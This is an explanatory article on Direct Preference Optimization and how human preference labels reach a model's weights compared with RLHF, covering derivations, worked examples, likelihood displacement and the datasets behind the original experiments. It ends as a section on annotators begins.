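# Direct Preference Optimization and whether it uses human feedback in its training loop

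## Preference data, reward models and the training loop

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) fine-tunes a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as better ("chosen") and the other as worse ("rejected"). In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) presented the method as a simpler way to achieve the goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure OpenAI had used to train its InstructGPT models a year earlier. DPO removes RLHF's separate network for scoring responses and the reinforcement learning that uses those scores.

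People often ask whether DPO uses human feedback in its training loop, but the question is ambiguous because humans may write the responses, judge them, or do both, either months before training starts or while it runs. These roles are easier to see in RLHF, which separates them more than DPO does.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in a response gives the probability of the whole response. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, and researchers call a model viewed this way a policy. Pretraining on a large body of text produces a policy that continues text plausibly, which can mean following a question with more questions instead of answering it.

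The usual first step is supervised fine-tuning. People write good responses to sample prompts, and training raises the probability the model gives each token of these demonstrations. Lambert explains in *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF that prompt tokens usually do not count towards the loss, so the model learns to write responses rather than prompts. For InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and fine-tuned GPT-3 on their demonstrations, using about 13,000 prompts (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

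Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot necessarily perform, such as steering a robot with many joints and a non-human shape. They showed people pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better. In their main experiments, contractors needed three to five seconds per pair. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, a behaviour with no obvious scoring formula.

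*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), which brought the approach to GPT-2, gives a reason to ask people for comparisons instead of grades. In early experiments, people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, while tests on synthetic tasks suggested that comparisons were almost as useful. Ranking several responses at once also saves labelers from rereading the prompt for each comparison. The InstructGPT labelers ranked between four and nine responses at a time, and a ranking of nine contains 36 pairs.

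Each comparison carries little information, and people disagree about which option is better. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) estimates that comparisons yield a few hundred bits per hour of a person's time. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. When Ziegler and colleagues themselves picked the best of four texts, they agreed in about 60% of cases, compared with 25% for random guessing. Any method that learns from such judgements must therefore account for noise in them.

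### The Bradley-Terry model

The standard way is a statistical model from 1952 that turns comparisons into scores. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the chance of a judge preferring response A to response B is

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(x, A)) / [exp(r(x, A)) + exp(r(x, B))]

Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(x, A)) gives a shorter form:

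P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Only the gap between the scores matters, and adding 10 to both changes nothing. With equal scores the chance is 50%. A gap of 1 gives 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' points estimates how likely one is to beat the other. (The 73% here has nothing to do with the agreement rate above. Two independent judges of a pair with a gap of 1 would agree only about 61% of the time, since 0.73² + 0.27² ≈ 0.61.)

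The model is a fairly crude approximation. It rules out circular preferences: if A beats B more often than not, and B beats C, then A must beat C by a wider margin than either. Real preferences can be circular. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out, they also drift during labelling, depend on framing, and have many dimensions that a single number can't capture. Christiano and colleagues corrected one defect by assuming that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people still make mistakes when one option is much better than the other.

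### Standard RLHF in three phases

RLHF begins with supervised fine-tuning, as described above. One copy of the resulting model becomes the starting policy for reinforcement learning. Another stays frozen as the reference model, which developers use to measure how far the policy has moved.

In the second phase the fine-tuned model writes several responses to each prompt and people rank them. A label is the judgement that one response of a pair is the better. Developers use the labels to fit a reward model, a separate network that takes in a prompt and a response and puts out one number. They commonly build it from the supervised model, replacing the last layer, which predicts tokens, with one that produces a score. Fitting means adjusting the weights until the scores, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, make the observed labels as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

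loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

If the chosen response scores one point above the rejected one, the loss is 0.31. If it scores one point below, the loss is 1.31, and the update to the weights is also larger.

InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters, compared with 175 billion for the largest policy, and its training set covered about 33,000 prompts. Ouyang and colleagues tested how well such a model generalises from one group of people to another by splitting their labelers into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of unseen labelers 69.6% of the time and those of the labelers they had trained on 72.4% of the time. The labelers agreed with each other at about the same rate, so there was little room for improvement.

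The third phase trains the policy against those scores, usually with an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses prompts alone; InstructGPT had about 31,000 of them at this stage, "without any human labels". The software draws a batch of prompts, the current policy writes a response to each, the reward model scores the responses, and PPO changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Then the cycle starts again with the changed policy. Two features of PPO matter here:

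- A further network, the value function, estimates what score to expect, so that a response gains probability only when it beats the estimate.
- PPO compares the probability of each token under the updated policy with its probability under the version that wrote the response, and clips that ratio, which limits how far one batch can move the policy.

A newer relative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several responses to the same prompt and measures each against the group's average score.

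Raising the score cannot be the whole aim. The reward model learned from responses that the supervised model wrote, and its scores mean less and less as the policy moves away from text of that kind. The objective therefore includes a penalty:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

E stands for the average over prompts x from the dataset and responses y that the policy π writes, π_ref is the reference model, and β (beta) sets the price of drift. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For a given prompt it is

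KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], summed over all responses y

The KL divergence of the policy from the reference model is an average over responses sampled from the policy. For each response, the value averaged is the logarithm of how many times more probable the response is under the policy than under the reference model. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as the policy concentrates on responses that the reference model would seldom produce.

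Suppose there are only two possible responses, A's reward is one point higher than B's, and the reference model writes each half the time. A policy that writes A 90% of the time raises the average reward by 0.4, and its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.37. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.04, which is much smaller than the gain, but if β is 1, the penalty is 0.37 and cancels nearly all of it.

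Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the KL penalty, including that it keeps the policy in the range where the reward model is valid and preserves some variety in the output. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained policies on four open datasets and checked them with a separate "golden" preference model as a proxy for the truth. As KL divergence from the starting model grew, quality first rose and then fell. Lambert reports in *Lecture 10* that several 2026 recipes for reasoning models and agents, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, leave out the KL penalty. He also notes that rewards from answer checkers are much less prone to this kind of over-optimisation than reward models are.

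People write demonstrations in the first phase and rank responses in the second. In InstructGPT's third phase, people take no part. The reward model scores responses that no person has read, so human judgement reaches the policy only through the reward model's fitted approximation of it.

RLHF can also collect human feedback during training. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the agent acted and learned while people compared clips of its recent behaviour and the reward model trained on their answers. In Ziegler and colleagues' summarisation experiments, PPO paused whenever human labelling fell behind a set schedule, and the reward model was fitted 19 more times after the initial round.

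### Four questions in one phrase

In a training loop, software repeatedly reads a batch, computes a loss and changes the weights. The question of whether a method has "human feedback in the training loop" combines four questions.

The responses in preference data may come from a person, the policy itself, an earlier copy of it, or an unrelated model. People can rank these responses, but so can another AI model (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF), a program that checks answers, or a fixed rule. The ranking may happen before the training run, between runs or during one. The resulting judgement can affect the policy's weights through a reward model's score, as in PPO, or a label can enter the policy's loss function directly.

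The answers vary independently, even within RLHF:

| | InstructGPT (2022) | Summarisation with online labels (2019) |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses that people judged? | Mostly the supervised models, sometimes a PPO-trained policy | The starting model, then the policy in training |
| Who ordered them? | Contractors, by ranking four to nine | Contractors, by picking the best of four |
| When? | Before the PPO run | Before and during the PPO run |
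| What carries the judgement to the weights? | Scores from a reward model fitted beforehand | Scores from a reward model that changes during the run |

Reinforcement learning distinguishes between offline and online training. Training is offline when all the responses and labels exist before the run begins. It is online when the current policy generates responses during the run and they are scored or labeled as training proceeds. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) treat the difference as a matter of degree, measured by s, the number of weight updates between refreshes of the model that generates responses. Fully online training has s = 1, offline training never refreshes that model, and they call the settings in between semi-online.

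This definition does not refer to human involvement. Tang and colleagues stress that the reward model in an online run typically learns from the same fixed set of preference pairs that an offline method would use. An ordinary PPO run is therefore online because it generates new responses during training, even though all its human labels were collected beforehand. Ziegler and colleagues instead applied "online" to the collection of human labels, and PPO still generated new text at every step in the runs they called offline. Readers therefore can't tell much about human involvement from the word "online" unless they know which meaning the writer intends.

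A response is on-policy if the model being trained wrote it, and off-policy if any other model did. The RLHF Book's *Definitions* distinguish a strict sense of on-policy, in which the text comes from exactly the current weights, from a looser one common in work on preference data. In the looser sense, responses from the supervised model still count as on-policy after preference training has begun to change it.

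Collection rounds are a middle option between a fixed dataset and a fully online run. Between training runs, the latest model writes new responses, and people or an AI judge label them. Ouyang and colleagues noted that their second and third phases could repeat in this way, with new comparisons on the current best policy used to train a new reward model and then a new policy. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert describes many rounds of feedback and optimisation as normal in modern post-training. No weights change while people label the responses, so whether those people are "in the loop" depends on whether the loop means a single run or the whole sequence of runs.

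## How DPO turns preference pairs into weight updates

DPO optimises the same KL-penalised objective as the reinforcement learning phase of RLHF. PPO does this by trial and error, but the objective also has an exact solution, which earlier researchers had derived. Rafailov and colleagues used that solution to rewrite the reward model's loss so that the policy itself scores the responses. DPO therefore trains the policy on stored preference pairs with ordinary supervised learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the full derivation, which needs little beyond logarithms.

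### The best policy for a given reward

Take a single prompt x and any reward function r. The KL penalty, like the reward, is an average over the policy's own responses, so the whole objective fits inside one average:

maximise E[r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

Dividing by β and reversing the sign turns this into a minimisation with the same solution. Because r/β equals log exp(r/β), the two terms then combine into one logarithm:

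minimise E[log(π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)))]

This is almost a KL divergence between the policy and the expression in the denominator. The obstacle is that the denominator does not sum to 1 over all responses, as a probability distribution must. Its actual sum has a name, the partition function:

Z(x) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), summed over all responses y

Dividing the denominator by Z(x) gives a proper distribution, π*, and leaves −log Z(x) over:

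minimise KL(π ‖ π*) − log Z(x), where π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) does not depend on the policy. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*. Its probability for each response is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

In the earlier example, response A had a reward one point above B's, and the reference model wrote each half the time. With β = 1, A's multiplier is e times B's, about 2.7, so the best policy writes A 73% of the time. Its reward minus penalty is 0.12 higher than the reference model's, compared with a gain of 0.03 for the policy that wrote A 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, A's multiplier is e¹⁰ times B's, about 22,000, and the best policy almost always writes A.

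Nobody can use the formula directly for a real language model, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ responses of 100 tokens.

### From the reward to the loss

Rafailov and colleagues read the formula in the other direction. Instead of asking which policy is best for a known reward, they asked which reward would make a given policy the best one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

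r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β · log Z(x)

In the two-response example with β = 1, if A's reward is 1 and B's is 0, log Z(x) is 0.62. The first term is 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, and adding 0.62 to each gives the original rewards.

The troublesome Z(x) is still there. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two scores, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so β · log Z(x) appears in both scores and cancels:

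P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π*(A|x) / π_ref(A|x)) − β · log(π*(B|x) / π_ref(B|x)))

The probability of a judge's choice now depends on two policies and nothing else. The last step is to put the trainable policy π where the unknown π* stood, and to adjust its weights until the recorded labels are as probable as possible. For one pair the loss is

loss = −log σ(β · log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β · log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

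This has the same form as the reward model's loss in RLHF, with a different score inside. The score is the implicit reward:

r̂(x, y) = β · log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

A response has a positive implicit reward if the policy is more likely than the reference model to write it, and a negative one if the policy is less likely to. The margin is the chosen response's implicit reward minus the rejected response's.

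Rafailov and colleagues prove that every reward function has exactly one equivalent of the form this substitution uses, β · log(π/π_ref), provided the reference model gives every response some probability. Two reward functions are equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. They then predict the same preferences and have the same best policy, so no set of comparisons could distinguish them. Whether a real training run ends at the same policy as RLHF depends on further conditions. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a loss for complete rankings, such as those the InstructGPT labelers produced, though Lambert notes that practitioners use it far less.

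The subtitle of their paper is "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", and Lambert thinks people often miss the point of it. DPO still fits a reward model, and anyone with both the trained policy and the reference model can use them to score new responses. Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) tested how good such scores are in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*, using a per-token version of the implicit reward. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO on UltraFeedback, a preference dataset. The trained model's scores ranked 75% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 60% of pairs from another dataset, HH-RLHF, where guessing would have scored 50%.

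### What each factor of the gradient does

Training moves the weights a small step against the gradient of the loss. The derivative of −log σ(u) with respect to u is −σ(−u), and the reference model's probabilities are constants, so the gradient for one pair is

gradient = −β · σ(r̂(x, rejected) − r̂(x, chosen)) · [∇log π(chosen|x) − ∇log π(rejected|x)]

The bracket sets the direction of the update, where ∇log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that raises the log-probability of response y fastest. Because of the minus sign in front, a step against the gradient pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down, giving the two terms equal weight.

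The σ factor is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong order under the current implicit rewards. It is 0.95 when the margin is −3 and 0.05 when the margin is 3, so the policy changes little on pairs it has already learned. Rafailov and colleagues report that this weight matters, because a simpler method that raised the chosen response's log-probability and lowered the rejected one's without the weight produced summaries consisting mostly of the word "when".

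The weight also determines how DPO averages over disagreement. Suppose a pair appears many times in a dataset and judges preferred response A 73% of the time. At a margin of 1.0 in A's favour, the many weak pushes towards A balance the fewer but stronger pushes towards B, and training stops there. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the general rule that a step makes a response more likely if its true chance of winning is higher than the chance the current policy implies. Most datasets, however, hold each pair only once, with one label. The loss for such a pair keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.127 at a margin of 2 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, and never reaches a minimum.

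β appears in the gradient twice, once in front and once inside the implicit rewards. A larger β therefore makes the early steps larger, and it also makes the weight shrink sooner, since a smaller change in the policy is enough to produce a given margin. With β = 0.1, a margin of 1.0 requires the two log-ratios to differ by 10, but with β = 0.5 a difference of 2 is enough. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) draws a practical warning from this. Two runs with different β can show the same loss while their KL divergences from the reference model differ several-fold, so developers cannot compare runs by their loss curves alone.

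### One training step

A single step of standard DPO goes as follows:

1. The software reads a batch of stored preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues used 64 at a time by default.
2. The policy processes each prompt followed by the chosen response, and then the same prompt followed by the rejected response. Adding up the log-probabilities of the response tokens gives one number per response. The reference model supplies the same two numbers, which makes four log-probabilities per pair.
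3. The software subtracts the reference values from the policy's, multiplies by β, takes −log σ of the difference and averages over the batch.
4. An optimiser changes the policy's weights to reduce that average. The reference model stays as it was.

Both responses already exist, so no model generates text during these steps. A language model can compute the probabilities of all the tokens in a finished text in one pass. PPO, by contrast, has to generate a response for every prompt in its batch, and a 500-token response normally takes 500 sequential passes.

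The reference model's values never change, so developers can compute them in advance. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) computed them once for all pairs before the first update, so the reference model did not need to be in memory during training. Lambert puts the saving in peak memory at 50%.

Nobody gives an opinion during these steps either. The judgement affects the loss only by determining which response the dataset lists as chosen. The standard loss doesn't account for how strongly the judge preferred that response, why, or who the judge was, so a unanimous verdict from ten experts produces the same update as a coin toss that picked the same response. Lambert counts this among the method's weaknesses, since people can express preferences in richer ways than a binary choice.

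The choice of reference model depends on where the responses came from, although the loss has no term for their source. Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the supervised model that generated the responses. If that model is unavailable, they first fine-tune a substitute on the chosen responses so that it assigns reasonable probabilities to text like that in the dataset.

### A worked example

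Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model assigns a log-probability of −40 to the chosen response and −38 to the rejected one, so it is about seven times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one (e² ≈ 7.4). The table shows the loss for three possible states of the policy.

| Policy's log-probabilities (chosen, rejected) | Implicit rewards (chosen, rejected) | Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
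|---|---|---|---|---|
| −40, −38 (start) | 0, 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.5 |
| −36, −44 | 0.4, −0.6 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −43, −51 | −0.3, −1.3 | 1.0 | 0.313 | 0.269 |

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, or about 0.693, for every pair. This is true even when the reference model favours the rejected response, because the loss depends only on how much the policy's probabilities for the two responses have changed from the reference model's.

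In the second row, training has raised the chosen response's log-probability by 4 and lowered the rejected one's by 6, as expected. Multiplied by β, these changes give implicit rewards of 0.4 and −0.6 and a margin of 1.0. The weight has dropped to 0.269, so another step on this pair would be roughly half as strong as the first.

Swapping only the label at the start of training leaves the loss at 0.693 and the weight at 0.5, but the two terms in the bracket change places. The update reverses exactly, raising the probability of the response it would have lowered. If the swap comes when the policy has reached the second row, the margin becomes −1.0, the loss 1.313 and the weight 0.731. The update is again in the opposite direction, with 2.7 times the weight it would have had under the original label.

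The third row has the same margin, loss and weight as the second, but the chosen response has become less likely. Its log-probability has fallen by 3, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was. The rejected response's log-probability has fallen further, by 13.

### Length-normalised DPO

The standard loss adds up log-ratios over all the tokens of a response, so a long response can build up a large implicit reward from small changes per token. For OLMo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers used a version that divides each log-ratio by the length of its response. As *Olmo 3* (2025) defines it,

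loss = −log σ((β / chosen length) · log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − (β / rejected length) · log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

The developers set β to 5, fifty times the usual 0.1, but the two values are not comparable because here β is effectively divided by each response's length in tokens. If both responses in the worked example were 50 tokens long, the effective β would be 5/50, or 0.1, and every number in the table would stay the same. If the rejected response were 100 tokens long, its effective β would be 0.05, and its fall of 6 in the second row would add 0.3 to the margin instead of 0.6.

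The developers trained on 150,000 to 260,000 pairs, depending on the model, with learning rates as low as 0.00000007. They tuned both the learning rate and the number of pairs because performance peaked and then declined with further training, and the peak varied by task.

### Likelihood displacement

The third row of the table is a common outcome. Several groups had noticed that the probabilities of both responses tend to fall during DPO training. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) named this likelihood displacement, which they define as a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses while training reduces the loss. Probabilities must sum to 1, so other responses, which no judge has compared with anything, become more likely. They call the displacement benign if those responses are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they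 are much worse.

A DPO update that pushes the chosen response up can still leave it less likely, because the same weights produce both responses and pushing the rejected one down can also lower a similar chosen one. In a simplified example, a language model places three answers on a line, with "Never" at −2, "No" at −1 and "Yes" at +1, and computes each answer's score by multiplying its position by an internal value h. Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" increases h. When h rises by 1, the score of "Never" falls by 2 and that of "No" falls by 1, so the gap between them widens as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 1, and "Yes" gains the probability that the other two lose.

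Razin and colleagues observed this in real models. They trained three models with DPO in separate runs, each on a single prompt with one-word answers, and used different prompts across runs. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and versions of "Yes" were among the words whose probability rose most. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the words that gained probability were other spellings such as "yes", which is harmless.

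Their second experiment used DPO solely to train models to refuse unsafe prompts. They took the prompts from the SORRY-Bench benchmark and had each model write two responses to every prompt. A judge model identified refusals, which ranked above compliance, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%.

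The shape of the loss contributes to the problem. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by driving the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one. This is also easier than raising the chosen response's probability, because the loss uses logarithms. Raising the chosen response's probability from 0.50 to 0.51 widens the gap in log-probabilities by 0.02, but lowering the rejected one's from 0.02 to 0.01 widens it by 0.69.

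In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to the derivation of DPO's loss. They show that the same loss follows from a different objective, which penalizes drift only on the responses in the dataset. The best policy for that objective gives each response in the dataset at most 37% (1/e) of its reference probability, as long as some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward. A typical dataset has only two responses per prompt, so that condition will nearly always hold.

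They also tracked the likelihood of individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on summarisation data. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. With GPT-4 as judge, the model's summaries beat the starting model's 51.8% of the time after one pass but 34.7% after four.

But displacement does not always do visible damage, and many successful models were trained with DPO. Im and colleagues offer an explanation. In their Llama model, most tokens' log-probabilities changed by less than 2.5, but the token that fell furthest in each response typically fell by about 10. So a drop of 3 in the chosen response's total log-probability, as in the worked example, could come from one unusual word while the rest of the response stayed as likely as before. Razin and colleagues also think that displacement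 is often benign in general instruction-following, and they do not claim that their refusal results hold everywhere.

### Remedies

Many proposed remedies change the loss so that the second and third rows of the table no longer have the same loss. The simplest adds a multiple of the supervised fine-tuning loss, −log π(chosen|x), which is 36 in the second row and 43 in the third. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar term in SLiC-HF, which appeared shortly before DPO. DPO-Positive, from 2024, adds a penalty only when the chosen response's probability falls below its probability under the reference model. With a penalty strength of 5, the second row would keep its margin of 1.0, while the third row's margin would drop to −0.5 and its loss would rise to 0.97.

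Im and colleagues argue that such terms raise the chosen response's probability too indiscriminately. Their version, N-DPO, adds a penalty when the combined probability of the two responses, adjusted for length, rises above or falls below its starting value. This lets probability move from the rejected response to the chosen one, but not easily to anything else. They compared the methods on AlpacaEval 2, where an AI judge compares a model's responses with GPT-4's and a correction removes the advantage of longer answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 21.7% after DPO and 25.0% after N-DPO, compared with 15.9% for DPO-Positive and 4.1% for DPO with a supervised term. Its average score on seven knowledge and reasoning benchmarks fell by 3.3 points with DPO and rose by 3.0 with N-DPO. The ranking was different for Mistral-7B-Instruct, where the supervised term gave the best benchmark results, with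 a gain of 3.9 points, while N-DPO lost 1.0. Im and colleagues also found that dividing by length without the new penalty worked less well.

Pipano and colleagues replaced the KL divergence in the derivation with another measure of drift. The resulting loss, SquaredPO, looks like DPO with a β that varies by response and grows as a response becomes less likely. For the chosen response in the third row, β would be 2.0 instead of 0.1. In their summarisation experiment, only 4.21% of the chosen responses that lost probability in the first pass kept losing it throughout, and the win rate against the starting model was still 51.0% after four passes. Chosen responses still lost probability on average, and after a single pass, which is how long many developers train, DPO scored slightly higher on standard benchmarks.

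*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (Sun, 2026) addresses a different weakness from DPO-Positive, although both methods are abbreviated DPOP. Before training, the reference model generates a response to each prompt by picking the most probable token at each step. Training then adds a penalty on that response, but only while the policy assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. On AlpacaEval 2, this raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score from 41.8% with DPO to 46.4%, and Gemma-2-9B-IT's from 66.9% to 78.2%.

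Sun did not measure displacement, and there is little reason to expect the penalty to prevent it. In the worked example, the penalty would apply at the start, where the policy's log-probabilities are −40 and −38, but not in either later row, including the one where the chosen response has become less likely. The response the reference model favours may also be a good one, and Sun leaves open how to tell when it should be penalised.

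Razin and colleagues predicted from theory that displacement is worst when the model has similar internal representations of the two responses. They turned this into a score, called CHES, that they can compute for each pair before training. They then trained models on sets of 512 pairs with different scores. The chosen responses' log-probabilities fell more in sets with higher scores, and rose in the set with the lowest scores. Earlier work had suggested counting the differences in wording between two responses, but that count did not predict displacement.

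The refusal experiment used only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. DPO on these pairs raised refusal rates more than adding a supervised term did. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but above that, refusal rates fell again.

Filtering on this scale discards most of the dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues against discarding difficult pairs and proposes MixDPO, which keeps them and organises training as a curriculum. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, it outperformed both DPO-Positive and an added likelihood term. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps difficult pairs, but treats them as comparisons that carry information about a hidden objective instead of feeding them directly to the DPO loss.

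Razin and colleagues also tried replacing the pairs. They used responses from SORRY-Bench, which come from a wide range of models and which human raters had labelled as refusing or complying. The two responses in each new pair were more distinct. When they ran DPO on these pairs with the same loss, the chosen responses became more likely and refusal rates did not drop.

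## Fixed datasets labelled by people

In the recipe from the original DPO paper, the starting model writes two responses to each prompt, people say which they prefer, and the developers store the labelled pairs. Training begins once the dataset is complete. Rafailov and colleagues add that developers would rather reuse a public dataset than generate responses and pay for labels. They mostly did this themselves, and none of their three experiments followed the recipe in full.

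### The data behind the first DPO results

Only the film-review experiment used the starting model's own responses, and no person ranked them. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large on reviews from the film site IMDb, gave it the first two to eight tokens of a review, and had it write four continuations. A sentiment classifier scored these, and the more positive of any two became the chosen response. Four continuations make six pairs, so 25,000 openings yielded 150,000 pairs. Because the classifier's score was the true reward by definition, the researchers could measure exactly how much reward each method achieved for a given KL divergence, which is impossible when the true reward is a human preference that can't be observed directly.

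The Reddit summary labels were about three years old. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had collected 64,832 comparisons at OpenAI for *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). The summaries came from the policy they were training, the supervised model it had started from, various baselines, and the "TL;DR" that each poster had written. People therefore wrote some of the summaries as well as supplying the labels. Rafailov and colleagues used these comparisons to train GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that had written none of the summaries.

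For dialogue, *Direct Preference Optimization* uses an Anthropic dataset, which it describes as 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two responses from a large, unknown model. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) explain in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the responses came from Anthropic's models, nearly all with 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with these models and picked one of two replies at every turn. About 86,000 comparisons used an early model that behaved much like a plain language model prompted with sample dialogues. Another 54,000 used a system that typically wrote 16 replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The last 22,000 involved RLHF-trained models, which Anthropic replaced roughly every week for five weeks. A conversation usually produced about four comparisons, so many of the dialogues in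 the dataset are probably stages of the same conversation.

| | Film reviews | Reddit summaries | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the responses? | The starting model | OpenAI's models, baselines and Reddit users | Anthropic's models |
| Who or what ordered them? | A sentiment classifier | Labelers trained by OpenAI | Crowdworkers |
| Comparisons in the dataset | 150,000 | 64,832 | About 170,000 |
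| Model trained with DPO | GPT-2-large | GPT-J | Pythia-2.8B |

Human feedback was in the training loop when Anthropic collected the weekly tranche, because its crowdworkers were judging models that changed in response to their judgements. Bai and colleagues call this online training. Anyone who downloads the same comparisons and runs DPO on them is training offline, on judgements of models that Anthropic retired long ago.

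### What the experiments found

Rafailov and colleagues compared the methods on film reviews in 22 training runs with different settings. DPO reached the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, even against a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. This is strong evidence that DPO optimises well, but it doesn't show how well DPO learns from people, because no people took part in the labelling.

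GPT-4 judged each model's summary of a post against the one the post's author had written. DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0, which means tokens are chosen without randomness. PPO was also more sensitive to temperature, and at high temperatures its summaries could be as poor as those of GPT-J before any fine-tuning.

Four points is not a large gap, and which method GPT-4 preferred depended on the wording of the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues checked its choices against those of 25 volunteers, mostly computer science students at Stanford, who compared DPO's summaries directly with PPO's. The volunteers preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements, with a range of roughly 52% to 64% from sampling error alone. On the same comparisons, GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% when it did not. The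 researchers used the concise version for their main results because it came closer to the volunteers' choices. Two volunteers looking at the same pair of summaries agreed 65% of the time.

PPO's 57% also comes from a single implementation. Stiennon and colleagues trained a slightly larger model with PPO on the same task, and their labelers preferred its summaries to those written by the Reddit posters about 65% of the time, even after a correction for length. The judges and models differ, so this figure is not directly comparable with DPO's 61%, but it suggests that PPO could have done better.

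The researchers then tested both models on news articles, which neither had trained on. DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries in 36% of comparisons and PPO's in 26%, even though PPO had also trained on unlabelled Reddit posts that DPO did not use.

The dialogue test is the weakest of the three because it had no working PPO baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tried a PPO model that another group had trained on the Anthropic data, but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia-2.8B model. They instead used best-of-128 sampling, in which a fine-tuned model generates 128 responses to each prompt and a reward model selects one. DPO did as well or better, and it was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the dataset's own chosen responses. They call best-of-128 a "rough proxy" for PPO because both pursue the same reward and best-of-128 had done respectably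 on summaries. However, best-of-128 doesn't change the model's weights, and its results can't show how a well-tuned PPO run would have performed on this dataset.

The people who took part in these evaluations did not affect the models. The volunteers' 272 judgements were reported in a results table, and the human feedback used in training came from other people, who had worked for OpenAI or Anthropic before DPO existed.

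### Annotators and their instructions

Whoever trains on a finished dataset accepts the choices of the people who built it. OpenAI and Anthropic made very different ones.

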